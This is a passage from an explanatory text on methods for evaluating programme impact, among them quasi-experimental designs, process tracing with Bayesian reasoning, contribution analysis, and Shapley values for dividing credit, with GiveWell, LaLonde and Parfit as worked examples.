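or the average outcome just above the cutoff minus the average just below it.

Few people score exactly 59 or 60, so researchers have to include applicants further from the cutoff. But applicants with higher entrance scores would do better on the later exam even without the college. If each extra point on the entrance test predicts half a point more on the later exam, comparing everyone who scored 60 to 69 with everyone who scored 50 to 59 overstates the college's effect by 5 points, so it appears to be 9 instead of 4. Researchers therefore fit a line to the results on each side of the cutoff and measure the gap between the two lines at 60.

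The estimate holds only near the cutoff because that is the only place where we can compare similar people who did and didn't attend the college. Everyone who scored 90 got in, so there are no rejected applicants with that score to compare them with. We could extend the lower line from 60 to 90, but the extension would be a guess. The strongest applicants might gain much less than 4 points because they would have learned the material anyway, or much more because they can keep up with harder teaching. The result helps the college decide whether to lower its cutoff to 58, but it doesn't show whether the college benefits its best students.

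The design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. Evaluators can test this by counting the applicants at each score. A dip at 59 and a pile at 60 suggest that examiners have raised their favourites' scores to the cutoff, which is the typical way the design fails. Evaluators can also check whether family income or earlier grades jump at 60. If a scholarship also starts at 60, the estimate will combine the effects of the college and the money. The same method can be used for any programme that ranks its applicants, such as a fellowship for researchers.

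### Instrumental variables

The draw in the French job-seekers' trial was an *instrument*, meaning something that changes whether people get the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. Outside a trial, researchers look for an instrument that already exists, such as how far people live from a training centre.

Let $Z$ be 1 for people who live near the centre and 0 for those who live far away. As in the French trial, the estimate divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in enrolment:

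$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z{=}1]-E[Y\mid Z{=}0]}{E[D\mid Z{=}1]-E[D\mid Z{=}0]}$$

If 30 percent of people living near a training centre enrol and only 10 percent of those far away do, living nearby raises enrolment by 20 percentage points. If those nearby also earn $200 more a year on average, the estimated effect of training is $200 ÷ 0.2 = $1,000 a year. This estimate applies to people who would enrol only if they lived near the centre, and it assumes that living nearby discourages nobody from enrolling.

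The estimate relies on the doubtful assumption that distance affects earnings only through training. Centres are often in towns, where there are more jobs. If living in a town adds $100 to everyone's earnings, training accounts for only $100 of the $200 difference, and its true effect is $500. The formula divides the $100 error by 0.2, which turns it into a $500 error in the estimate. The less an instrument changes enrolment, the more it magnifies such errors.

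Researchers can check whether people living near the centre and people living far from it earned the same before it opened. They can also look at people whom the centre doesn't accept, such as pensioners. If those who live nearby also have higher incomes than those who live far away, distance must affect income in some way other than through the centre.

### Synthetic control

When a single state or country changes a policy, it may have no good match. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of other places, with weights chosen so that the average closely follows the treated place before the change. The average's path after the change serves as the counterfactual. This assumes that the average would have kept tracking the treated place if the policy had not changed.

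In 2010 Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used the synthetic control method to study California's tobacco programme, which raised the tax on cigarettes in 1989. No other state resembled California, but cigarette sales in a mixture of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut had closely matched California's until then. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packets per person lower than in the mixture.

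To check this result, the study built a synthetic control for each of the other 38 states, as if that state had introduced the programme. California drifted further from its synthetic control than any other state did, relative to how closely each state had matched its own control beforehand. If several other states had drifted as far, the method could not have distinguished the effect of California's programme from ordinary drift.

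A synthetic control misleads when something else happens to the treated place, or when the policy affects the places in the mixture. If Californians drove to Nevada for cheaper cigarettes, for example, sales would fall in one state and rise in the other, and the programme would seem to have prevented more smoking than it did. A close match over only a few years is weak evidence, because some mixture will fit by luck if there are enough places to combine.

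### LaLonde's test

Evaluators usually can't check whether such an estimate was right. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found a way to do so, using an American experiment called National Supported Work. In that experiment, people with very poor prospects, including women on welfare and men who had left prison or used drugs, were chosen at random to be offered up to a year of job training. In the samples LaLonde used, training raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

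LaLonde then replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment might have done. He applied the standard methods of the time, including difference-in-differences. Many of the estimates were large and negative, as if training had made people poorer. They also varied widely from one method to another, and the usual statistical tests did little to show which to believe.

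The comparison groups were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the training, men in the experiment earned about $3,000 on average, while men in the two surveys earned about $14,000 and $19,000. LaLonde concluded that evaluations of this kind could contain large errors that nobody knew about.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They limited their analysis to men with two years of earlier earnings data and used propensity scores to compare the trainees only with similar men from the surveys. Their estimates came close to the experiment's result for those men, which was $1,794.

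Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with a range of modern methods. They also trimmed the samples to improve overlap, dropping most of the survey men and some trainees, so each trimmed sample has its own experimental result.

| Source of the comparison men | Experiment | Unadjusted difference | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several near $1,794 |
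| The same, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | Clustered around $1,911 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | $1,794 | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| The same, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

The modern methods seem to work with the first survey. With the second, trimming made their estimates agree, but on an answer that looks wrong, although the estimates are too imprecise for us to be sure. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, because they all fail if the groups differ in some unrecorded way.

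The placebo test failed with both surveys. Imbens and Xu treated 1975 earnings as the outcome, although the training came later and could not have changed them. The experiment correctly showed almost no effect, but every method that compared trainees with men from the surveys showed a large loss. The main estimates could still be right, because they adjust for 1975 earnings and the placebo test cannot. But an evaluator without an experiment would have had little reason to trust them.

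Even when the estimated average effect was accurate, the estimates for different kinds of trainee often were not. Imbens and Xu's estimates for these groups ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the experimental data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the first survey before trimming. The survey estimates suggested that training had harmed over a quarter of the trainees.

Imbens and Xu conclude that these methods can be highly credible when checks support their assumptions. Their example is a study of how the size of a lottery prize affected the later earnings of players in Massachusetts. The researchers had data on six years of earnings before the win, and the placebo tests showed no sign that the assumptions failed. Luck had also largely determined who won more.

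### Advertising at Facebook

LaLonde knew only a few facts about each person, which could explain his failures. For *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer had over 5,000 facts about each Facebook user. They used 663 large advertising experiments in which Facebook had randomly kept some users from seeing a campaign. To imitate an advertiser without an experiment, they ignored that control group and compared users who had seen the advertisement with users who could have seen it but did not. They adjusted for the recorded differences by matching and by a newer machine-learning method.

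| Median increase caused by the advertisement | Experiment | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Each campaign tracked several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. The machine-learning estimate differed from the experiment's by a statistically significant amount in 75 percent of them, and the matching estimate in 89 percent. With millions of users per experiment, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, but a median of 24 percent instead of 5 is a large difference.

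Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Each time Facebook has space for an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction, and the winner depends partly on how likely the user is to respond. Facebook doesn't usually keep the details of each auction, so researchers can't reconstruct why one person saw the advertisement and another did not. In a 2021 study that Gordon and colleagues describe, Tunuguntla built his own bidding system and kept those details, and his estimate matched the result of an experiment. This is only one case, but it suggests that knowing how an advertisement reached people can be more useful than knowing thousands of facts about them.

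The results of LaLonde and of Gordon and colleagues show that a long list of adjustments is not enough. Most firms nevertheless measure the effects of their advertising from ordinary business records, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), and often spend more where they already expect more demand. Neither LaLonde nor Gordon and colleagues tested regression discontinuity or synthetic control, so their results don't show how often those designs succeed.

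### Choosing a design

The choice of comparison should start from how people came to be treated, as Imbens and Xu also advise. Before looking at any outcomes, an evaluator should find out who decided on treatment and what they knew, preferably by asking them.

| How people came to be treated | Design to use |
|---|---|
| Their score, age or address fell on one side of a fixed line | Regression discontinuity |
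| Something unrelated to their prospects made treatment easier to get | Instrumental variables |
| Their area started earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to where its outcomes were heading | Difference-in-differences |
| They live in the one place that changed its policy, and there are long records for other places | Synthetic control |
| Someone chose them using information that the evaluator also has | Matching |
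| They volunteered, or someone chose them, for reasons that nobody recorded | None of these |

If more than one row applies, the evaluator should usually prefer the higher one, where the people treated and those who chose them had less influence over who got the treatment. In the case described in the last row, adjusting for whatever data exist may produce a precise estimate whose error is unknown. It is better to report that the effect is unknown and, when the programme next takes people in, to record the reasons for each choice, set a cutoff or draw lots.

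## Judging a single case that has no comparison group

When an action has no comparison group, the evaluator has to look for evidence inside the case itself, as a detective does. Political scientists call this *process tracing*. For example, a charity that campaigns for a law can't randomly choose which parliaments to target, and the law passes only once. A ministry that takes advice on buying a drug has no identical counterpart that went without the advice, and nobody can make the same scientific discovery twice.

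The evaluator lists possible explanations for the outcome, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. A missing trace counts as evidence only if there was good reason to expect it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears from its stable at night. The police suspect a stranger who had been lurking nearby. But the stable dog would have barked at a stranger, and it made no noise, so Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor.

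### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a senate bans lead paint by one vote, and one of the senators who voted for the ban had opposed it a year earlier. A charity claims that its campaign changed her vote, meaning that she would have opposed the ban again without the campaign. She might instead have switched because her party's leaders told her to.

To judge a piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates how probable that evidence would be if the charity's claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. These two probabilities define four tests. The table uses invented numbers, and its last two columns assume that the claim had a one in three chance of being true before the evaluator looked at the evidence.

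| Test | Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Chance the claim is true if the evidence turns up | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | She praised the campaign after the vote | 60% | 40% | 43% | 25% |
| Hoop | Campaigners met her or her staff before she switched | 95% | 60% | 44% | 6% |
| Smoking gun | Before the vote, she sent colleagues a figure that only the campaign had published | 20% | 5% | 67% | 30% |
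| Doubly decisive | Her private diary, which explains all her votes, gives the campaign's briefing as her reason | 95% | 5% | 90% | 3% |

The hoop test is useful mainly when a claim fails it. A true claim will almost always pass, but so will many false ones, because campaigners try to meet every senator whose vote is in doubt. If the senator had promised her party to switch before any campaigner contacted her, the charity is almost certainly wrong. Finding a smoking gun is strong evidence for the claim, but not finding one means little, because few senators would quote such a figure even if the campaign had persuaded them.

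No evidence makes an explanation certain, so Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, withdraws the wording that he and textbooks once used, which described passing a hoop test as necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking gun test as sufficient. For example, a meeting may be missing from the records because an assistant forgot to write it down. Mahoney, another political scientist, points out that if there is much doubt of this kind, hoop and smoking gun tests become no stronger than straw-in-the-wind tests. BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators, warns that the more decisive kinds of evidence are rarely available in practice.

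### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. If $H$ is the charity's claim and $E$ the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the evidence. A chance of one in three means odds of 1 to 2. The second is the likelihood ratio, 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 for the quoted figure. Multiplying ½ by 4 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 percent chance. A sceptic who began with odds of 1 to 10 would finish at 4 to 10, or 29 percent, and could reasonably want more evidence.

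Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they are independent. Four straws in the wind, each with a ratio of 1.5, multiply to about 5, more than the quoted figure's 4. But suppose the senator also used the figure in a newspaper article, which her office copied from her letter to colleagues. Someone who counts both would multiply by 4 twice and reach odds of 8 to 1, or 89 percent. Once we know about the letter, the article is equally likely whether or not the campaign changed her vote, so its ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 2 to 1. Similarly, three campaigners who all heard the story from the same colleague should count as one witness.

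Leaving out a rival explanation can distort the result just as much. Perhaps the senator had already decided to switch because paint makers in her state had stopped using lead, and then told her staff to find a figure to justify it. In that case, she might have used the campaign's figure with a probability of, say, 35 percent. If this explanation and the party's orders are equally likely, the probability of the evidence when the charity is wrong is the average of 5 and 35 percent, or 20 percent, the same as when the charity is right. The ratio is then 1 instead of 4, and the letter no longer supports the charity's story. If the omitted explanation made the figure even more likely, finding it would count against the charity's story, even though that story predicts it.

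Evaluators should also report the traces they looked for but did not find. If they searched for four independent smoking guns of this strength and found only one, the chance that the charity is right falls from 67 percent to about 54 percent.

Political scientists disagree about whether to use numbers. Critics cited by Bennett think explicit calculation is impractical and conveys false precision, since the probabilities are usually guesses. He replies that researchers have to make these assumptions anyway, and that writing them down lets others see and question them. For example, someone who moves from 40 percent confidence to 95 percent has implicitly treated the evidence as about 28 times as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false, and may not want to defend that. In 2014 Bennett knew of no full study that had done the calculation throughout. A sensible compromise is to calculate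 with a range of ratios. If the ratio for the senator's letter could be anywhere from 2 to 8, the chance that the charity is right is between 50 and 80 percent.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a complete account of how something happened may not show whether it would have happened anyway. If a campaign persuaded a senator to switch her vote, but her party's leaders were going to order her to switch the next morning, the campaign did not change how she voted. The evaluator therefore has to investigate what other people were about to do, as well as what the campaign did.

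The effect of a scientific discovery is often that people learn something sooner, and the best evidence of how much sooner is in the papers of the discoverer's rivals. Charles Darwin's notebooks show that he had worked out natural selection by the end of the 1830s. But in 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the same idea independently, sent him an essay describing it. Without Darwin, the world would still have had the theory at about that time, though probably with much less evidence behind it.

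Advice to a government can also affect when something happens. GiveWell (2026) is fairly confident that a grant for technical help with the malaria vaccine in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi brought the rollout forward by a year. It is much less sure what similar help achieved in Tanzania.

### Pneumonia treatment in Tanzania

Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell recommended three grants totalling about $13 million to Results for Development (R4D), a non-profit that helped Tanzania's government keep amoxicillin in stock. The drug is the standard treatment for childhood pneumonia. R4D first bought tablets itself, then focused on helping the health ministry forecast demand and buy its own.

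The share of facilities with amoxicillin rose from about 50 to about 90 percent, but the ministry might have managed this without R4D. In a GiveWell webinar, Salisbury cited the slower rise in stocks of other medicines as some evidence that R4D had helped. The figures in GiveWell's written lookback do not fully support this claim. Surveyors tracked four of the other medicines only from May 2020, and stocks of two of those then rose faster than stocks of amoxicillin.

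| Percentage of facilities with the medicine in stock | May 2020 | March 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin tablets | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Zinc and rehydration salts in one pack | 69 | 59 | −10 |
| Penicillin for injection | 84 | 90 | +6 |
| Iron and folic acid | 76 | 90 | +14 |
| Paracetamol | 62 | 99 | +37 |

The grants appear to have raised amoxicillin stocks by 20 percentage points over these two years or lowered them by 27, depending on which medicine is used for comparison. R4D favours packs of zinc and rehydration salts, because outside funding for both the packs and amoxicillin ended in 2016. But the ministry could buy zinc and the salts separately, so it had less reason to restock the packs, and using them for comparison may overstate the grants' effect. GiveWell calls it a mistake not to have chosen a comparison medicine in advance.

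The earlier years look better for R4D. Between March 2017 and May 2020, the share of facilities with amoxicillin tablets rose from 48 to 80 percent, while the share with co-trimoxazole, another antibiotic, fell from 73 to 70 percent. The programme had supplied about 29 million amoxicillin tablets in 2017, slightly more than a year's demand, so it could plausibly have raised stocks. R4D guessed that without the programme, the government would have bought three months' supply each year and 25 percent of facilities would have had the drug. GiveWell (2019) relied heavily on this guess, although it came from the organisation under review. No one measured stocks before the first shipment arrived, because GiveWell thought it wrong to delay a scarce medicine for a survey.

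Salisbury also looked for evidence of how R4D's advice had worked. The ministry used to forecast demand from the amount of amoxicillin that clinics had given out. Clinics that had run out gave out none, so shortages made demand look low and the ministry ordered too little again. R4D helped the ministry add estimates of population and of how common pneumonia was, which raised the forecast by 35 percent. The chief pharmacist responsible for the drug confirmed this when R4D was not in the room, and both he and R4D said the ministry had followed the new forecast.

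This was a hoop test, and R4D passed it. If the ministry had ignored the new forecast, that part of R4D's story would have been false. But the ministry might have corrected its forecast without R4D, especially since the government began to require facility-based forecasts for all health supplies in 2019. The pharmacist's general praise is only a straw in the wind. He had worked with R4D throughout and wanted the help to continue, so he had reason to speak well of it whether or not it worked. His account of the forecasting is better evidence, because someone could check it against the ministry's orders.

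The results after R4D stepped back are also hard to interpret. By 2024 the ministry was paying for all the tablets with money it had raised itself. Stocks dipped, but R4D reports that an average of 87 percent of facilities had tablets in 2025. High stocks would be likely whether R4D had left behind a better system or the ministry could have managed without help all along.

GiveWell now estimates that the grants did about nine times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, up from the five times it expected. Its plausible range is two to 13 times, which reflects only uncertainty about what stocks would have been without R4D. The true uncertainty is wider, because GiveWell did not re-examine how many lives the drug saves. An earlier study in three regions found that clinicians recognised only 18 percent of pneumonia cases but prescribed amoxicillin in about half of all cases, often after diagnosing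 something else.

### Contribution analysis

Evaluators of campaigns and advice often use *contribution analysis*, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed for programmes that have no usable comparison group. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, recalls that Mayne wanted people in development work to look critically at their own reasoning and results. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, sets out six steps:

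1. State the question about cause and effect.
2. Write a theory of change, including the risks to it.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each part of it.
4. Assemble the "contribution story" and consider challenges to it.
5. Look for more evidence where the story is weak.
6. Revise the story.

Mayne accepts that a programme contributed if its plan was plausible, its staff carried the plan out, the expected results followed, and the evaluator has taken other influences into account. This conclusion is weaker than an estimate of the effect. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a consultancy's guide to evaluating advocacy, recommends the method for learning what part different actors played in a result, but not for calculating a return on investment.

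Critics object that the method tends to confirm the programme's own story, because the evaluator starts from that story and gathers evidence about it. The Tanzanian grants had a plausible plan, R4D did the work, and stocks rose, but all of this could be true even if the ministry would have done as well alone. Only Mayne's last condition deals with that possibility. Lemire's *Contribution Analysis* (2010) finds that the method is good at identifying outside influences but lacks an adequate way to judge how much they mattered. R4D's *Reducing Child Mortality in Tanzania by Increasing Access to Pediatric Pneumonia Treatment* shows the risk, since it attributes the rise in stocks, which reached 93 percent by 2023, to the strategy that R4D and the government had developed.

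Mayne answered his critics in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), arguing that a robust theory of change protects against bias and that what the people involved think of the programme's contribution should not be central to the verdict. A detailed theory helps because it makes more predictions that could fail. But he gave outside causes only a limited role in the verdict, which doesn't answer Lemire. In the senator's case, the quoted figure supported the charity only until someone thought of another reason for her to use it.

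A better safeguard is to combine the method with process tracing, as Mayne himself proposed with Barbara Befani in 2014. The evaluator then has to ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the programme had made no difference. It also helps to write down the rival explanations and choose any comparison before seeing the data. Someone with no stake in the programme can then argue for the strongest rival. For future grants, GiveWell wants to find "neutral spectators", people who know the work first-hand but gain nothing from calling it a success. For the lead paint ban, these might be journalists who covered the senate. The evaluator should also interview senators who voted against the ban.

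## Dividing an effect among several contributors

Suppose a campaign persuaded a senator to switch her vote, and the senate then banned lead paint by 50 votes to 49. The ban would have failed without her vote, so both she and the campaign made the difference. But the ban also depended on each of the other 49 senators who voted for it, so adding up the senators' individual effects gives 50 bans. If the vote had been 60 to 39, no single senator would have changed the outcome, and the same sum would give zero bans even though the senate passed one.

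### Why individual effects don't add up

Take two contributors, A and B, and let $v(S)$ be the value of what a group $S$ would achieve without anyone else. A's effect is $v(AB) - v(B)$, and B's is $v(AB) - v(A)$. The two effects add up to

$$v(AB) + \big[v(AB) - v(A) - v(B)\big]$$

The bracket is the gap between what A and B achieve together and the sum of what each would achieve alone. Unless it is zero, their effects don't add up to the result.

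| Situation | A alone | B alone | Together | A's effect | B's effect | Sum of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result needs both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Either is enough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each does a separate half | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Philosophers call the result in the second row *overdetermined*, because it had more causes than it needed.

As the blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* points out, a donor whose gift was necessary to save a life did save a whole life, and so did everyone else whose help was necessary. These claims don't contradict each other, but nobody should add them together.

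### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases in which several people produce an effect together in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The first mistake is to measure the effect of your action by your share of the total effect.

In his example, rising water has trapped 100 miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could join the rescue or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. Four others will go to the platform whether you join them or not. In a second version, only three others will go, so the miners will die without you, but you could save 50 people elsewhere.

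| | Your equal share if you join | Lives you could save elsewhere | Total saved if you join | Total saved if you go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mission | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Second mission | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Someone who compares the first two columns will make the wrong choice both times. Parfit concluded that you should choose the act that leads to the most lives being saved, however many other people helped to save them.

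The second mistake, according to the book, is to consider only the effects of single acts. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made him worse off. Parfit thought each still acted wrongly, because the two shots together harmed the man.

The other three mistakes are to ignore small chances, small effects and imperceptible effects when they involve very many people. Parfit put the chance that one vote in a large, closely fought state decides an American presidential election at about one in 100 million. There were then about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate would benefit each of them by $b$ on average, the expected benefit of voting is 200 million × $b$ ÷ 100 million, or $2b$. If 1,000 people each pour a pint of water into a cart for 1,000 thirsty men, each pint gives each man too little to notice, but together they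 give every man a pint.

The second mistake drew the most criticism. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit had assumed each person's responsibility could easily be derived from the total effect of many acts. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, found that Parfit was inconsistent because he held the gunman's participation against him, although his shot made no difference, but gave the unnecessary fifth rescuer no credit for participating.

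By then Parfit had changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew his claim that the second mistake was a mistake and argued that the effects of single acts are enough. He distinguished what would in fact have been best from what a person had reason to expect. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had good reason to expect that his own shot would kill, so we can blame each for shooting. If they had agreed to shoot together, the harmful act was the agreement, because each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing, when the death was not yet certain.

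The remaining case is a gunman who never agreed to anything but was certain that the other would fire. Parfit thought the blame might then depend on the gunman's motive. This is less tidy than the book's answer, but it helps evaluators in practice, because when a result seems overdetermined, they can look for an earlier moment when someone's choice still mattered.

### The Shapley value

Some purposes do call for shares that add up to the total. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to calculate them. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the result grows when they arrive, and take the average over every possible order of arrival. For $n$ contributors, the share of contributor $i$ is

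$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum covers every group $S$ that doesn't include $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of people in the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those people arrive before $i$.

This is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole result.
- Two people who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares.
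- Someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the same people produce two separate results, each person's share of the two combined is the sum of their shares in each.

The third condition does not follow from the others, although Sempere (2019) suggests that it does in *Shapley values*, an essay in favour of using the rule to assess charitable work. Splitting every result equally among everybody on the list would meet the other three conditions, but would give a share even to someone who had done nothing.

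Now suppose a result worth 100 needs A and at least one of B and C. For example, A could be an organisation with one vacancy, and B and C could be two equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle.

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival produces the result |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A produces the result in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. Their shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the result, or about 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7. Their effects are 100, 0 and 0, because the organisation (A) is indispensable and either applicant (B or C) could replace the other.

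With $k$ applicants, the organisation produces the result in every order except those where it arrives first, so its share is $k/(k+1)$. If there are six applicants, the organisation gets 85.7% and each applicant gets 2.4%. Sempere gives those figures for seven applicants, but the correct figures are 87.5% and 1.8%.

### Effects for decisions, shares for credit

The equal shares in Parfit's rescue missions are also Shapley values, because the rescuers are interchangeable. A rescuer who chooses a mission by comparing that share with the number of people they could save elsewhere makes the first mistake Parfit identifies.

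Deciding well requires estimating the difference your choice will make, given what other people are likely to do. If there is a 90 percent chance that C would take the job if B doesn't, B's taking it has an expected effect of 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected effect is 50. B's Shapley value is 16.7 in both cases, because it depends on a count of possible orders, not on what C is likely to do. If B's choice would also change what C does, B's estimate should include that too.

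Sempere argues for using Shapley values in decisions as well, with an example about two donors. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while Q and R each cost $1,000 and produce 10 units. This table gives the total good from each combination of gifts, assuming that P produces nothing if it is only half funded.

| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
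| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

If both give to P, each has an effect of 15, and neither can do better by switching alone. If they compared their shares instead, they would each find 7.5 from P and 10 from the other project, so both would switch and the total would rise to 20. Similarly, twenty people might each be indispensable to a project worth 100 when each could have produced 10 alone, for a total of 200. Sempere concludes that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good, and offers an informal proof. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further, calling the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such effects when people cooperate.

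Alice and Bob have a real problem, but they can solve it without calculating shares. If they talk, they can see that 20 is more than 15. Even if they can't talk, Parfit's draft suggests that each should aim for the best outcome, because each can predict that the other will. And if Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P, using shares would lead Alice to the worse choice. She would give to Q because 10 is more than 7.5, and the total would be 10 instead of 15.

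A defender of the Shapley value could reply that we should define $v(S)$ as the best that each group could do with all its options. In the first rescue mission, the value for all five people would then be 110. But to get that number, somebody must already have worked out that one of them should go elsewhere, so the Shapley value would divide up the 110 lives only after the useful thinking was done.

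Shares are more useful for rewards. Suppose a prize fund wants to pay $100 for a result worth $100. If it paid people according to their individual effects, it would owe $200 when the result needed two people and nothing when either would have been enough. Few people would then work on a problem that a rival might also solve. If the fund paid according to Shapley values, it would always pay $100 in total, and two equally good rivals would get $50 each.

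But the shares depend on whom the evaluator lists as a contributor. Sempere imagines an Indian state of 10 million people that spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 percent of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and another 5 percent, or 500,000 people, get vaccinated. Those extra vaccinations required both the state's vaccines and the charity's reminders.

| How the evaluator lists the government | Charity's share of the extra vaccinations | Charity's cost for each one in its share |
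|---|---|---|
| As one contributor | 250,000 | $0.40 |
| As ten agencies, all of them necessary | about 45,000 | $2.20 |

The reminders cause 500,000 vaccinations in both rows, at $0.20 each, so they have not become five times worse value. The calculation also requires a value for every possible group of contributors. Ten contributors form 1,024 groups, most of which never worked without the other contributors. For a prize, it may be fairer if the contributors agree on a simpler split before they start.

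Courts have a different purpose again. Eggleston cites American legal guidance that makes two people each fully liable for a death that either alone would have caused. In a 1948 case, two hunters fired at a quail and a third hunter was hit. The court held each responsible for the entire injury unless he could prove that he hadn't caused it. Otherwise the injured man might have got nothing, because each hunter could have blamed the other.

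### What someone else would have done

An actor's *replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing. It matters most to funders and to people choosing jobs, which other applicants might have filled anyway. Suppose a funder pays for a project worth $V$, and there is a probability $p$ that another funder would have paid instead. If that funder can now spend its money on something worth $W$, the expected effect of the first grant is

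$$(1-p)V + pW$$

GiveWell calls this kind of replacement "funging", from "fungibility". It estimated funging at 10 to 20 percent for the dispensers grant because it expected other water funders to favour better access to water over cleaner water, and because Evidence Action had struggled to raise money for the programme. At 15 percent, if the other funder's next-best project was half as good as the dispensers, the grant's effect would be 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 92.5 percent of the programme's value.

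Replacing another funder can even be good. If that funder spends the money it saves on something better than the project ($W > V$), the grant's effect is larger than the project's own value.

Experts GiveWell spoke to after making the grant broadly agreed that other funders neglect water quality. GiveWell's money for the Kenyan dispensers ran out at the end of 2024, and GiveWell planned to look at how much of the gap Evidence Action had filled from other sources. The amount filled is good evidence about replaceability because the original funder actually left. It could still mislead if other funders avoid a programme because GiveWell has dropped it.

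### Acceleration

Often someone else would have done the same thing, but later. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that something can be a cause of an event if, without it, the event would have happened at a different time or in a different way. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, uses this idea to explain how a killer can cause the death of a man who was about to die anyway. But he also notes that a cool breeze that slightly altered the bullet's course would then count as a cause. An evaluator therefore has to ask how much earlier something happened, and what the extra time was worth:

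$$\text{effect} \approx \text{time gained} \times \text{value per unit of time}$$

If a vaccine prevents 10,000 deaths a year and its inventor was six months ahead of the nearest rival, the inventor prevented about 5,000 deaths, not all the deaths the vaccine will ever prevent.

The time gained should be measured by how much sooner people use a discovery, not just how much sooner it is made. Suppose a vaccine takes ten years to reach everyone who needs it. If discovering it a year sooner brings the whole rollout forward by a year, slightly more people will be protected at each point in those ten years, and the gains will add up to one full year's benefit. If a shortage of factories keeps the rollout from finishing any sooner, the gain will be smaller.

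Simultaneous discoveries give some idea of how long a discovery would have been delayed without the person credited with it. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently.

The dates suggest that Gottfried Leibniz brought calculus to most mathematicians sooner, although Sempere uses its invention as an example of overdetermination in which neither he nor Isaac Newton had any effect. Newton worked out his version in the mid-1660s, about ten years before Leibniz, but Leibniz published first, in 1684, and Newton didn't publish a full account until 1704. Without Leibniz, most mathematicians might have waited up to 20 years longer, unless Newton had published sooner. Newton's ten-year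 lead did much less for people who hadn't seen his papers. Gregor Mendel did publish his laws of inheritance, in 1866, but hardly anyone used them until other botanists reached similar results in 1900, so his 34-year lead gained the world very little time.

A list of simultaneous discoveries is a biased sample, however. Once somebody publishes a result, slower rivals usually read it and stop. Someone who would have needed five more years never makes the discovery independently, so the list contains too many discoveries made a short time apart. It also leaves out discoveries that nobody else was close to making. On the other hand, a rival who was a month away may have abandoned the work and never mentioned it. For a particular discovery, it is better to find out how many other groups were working on the problem and which steps they still had to take.

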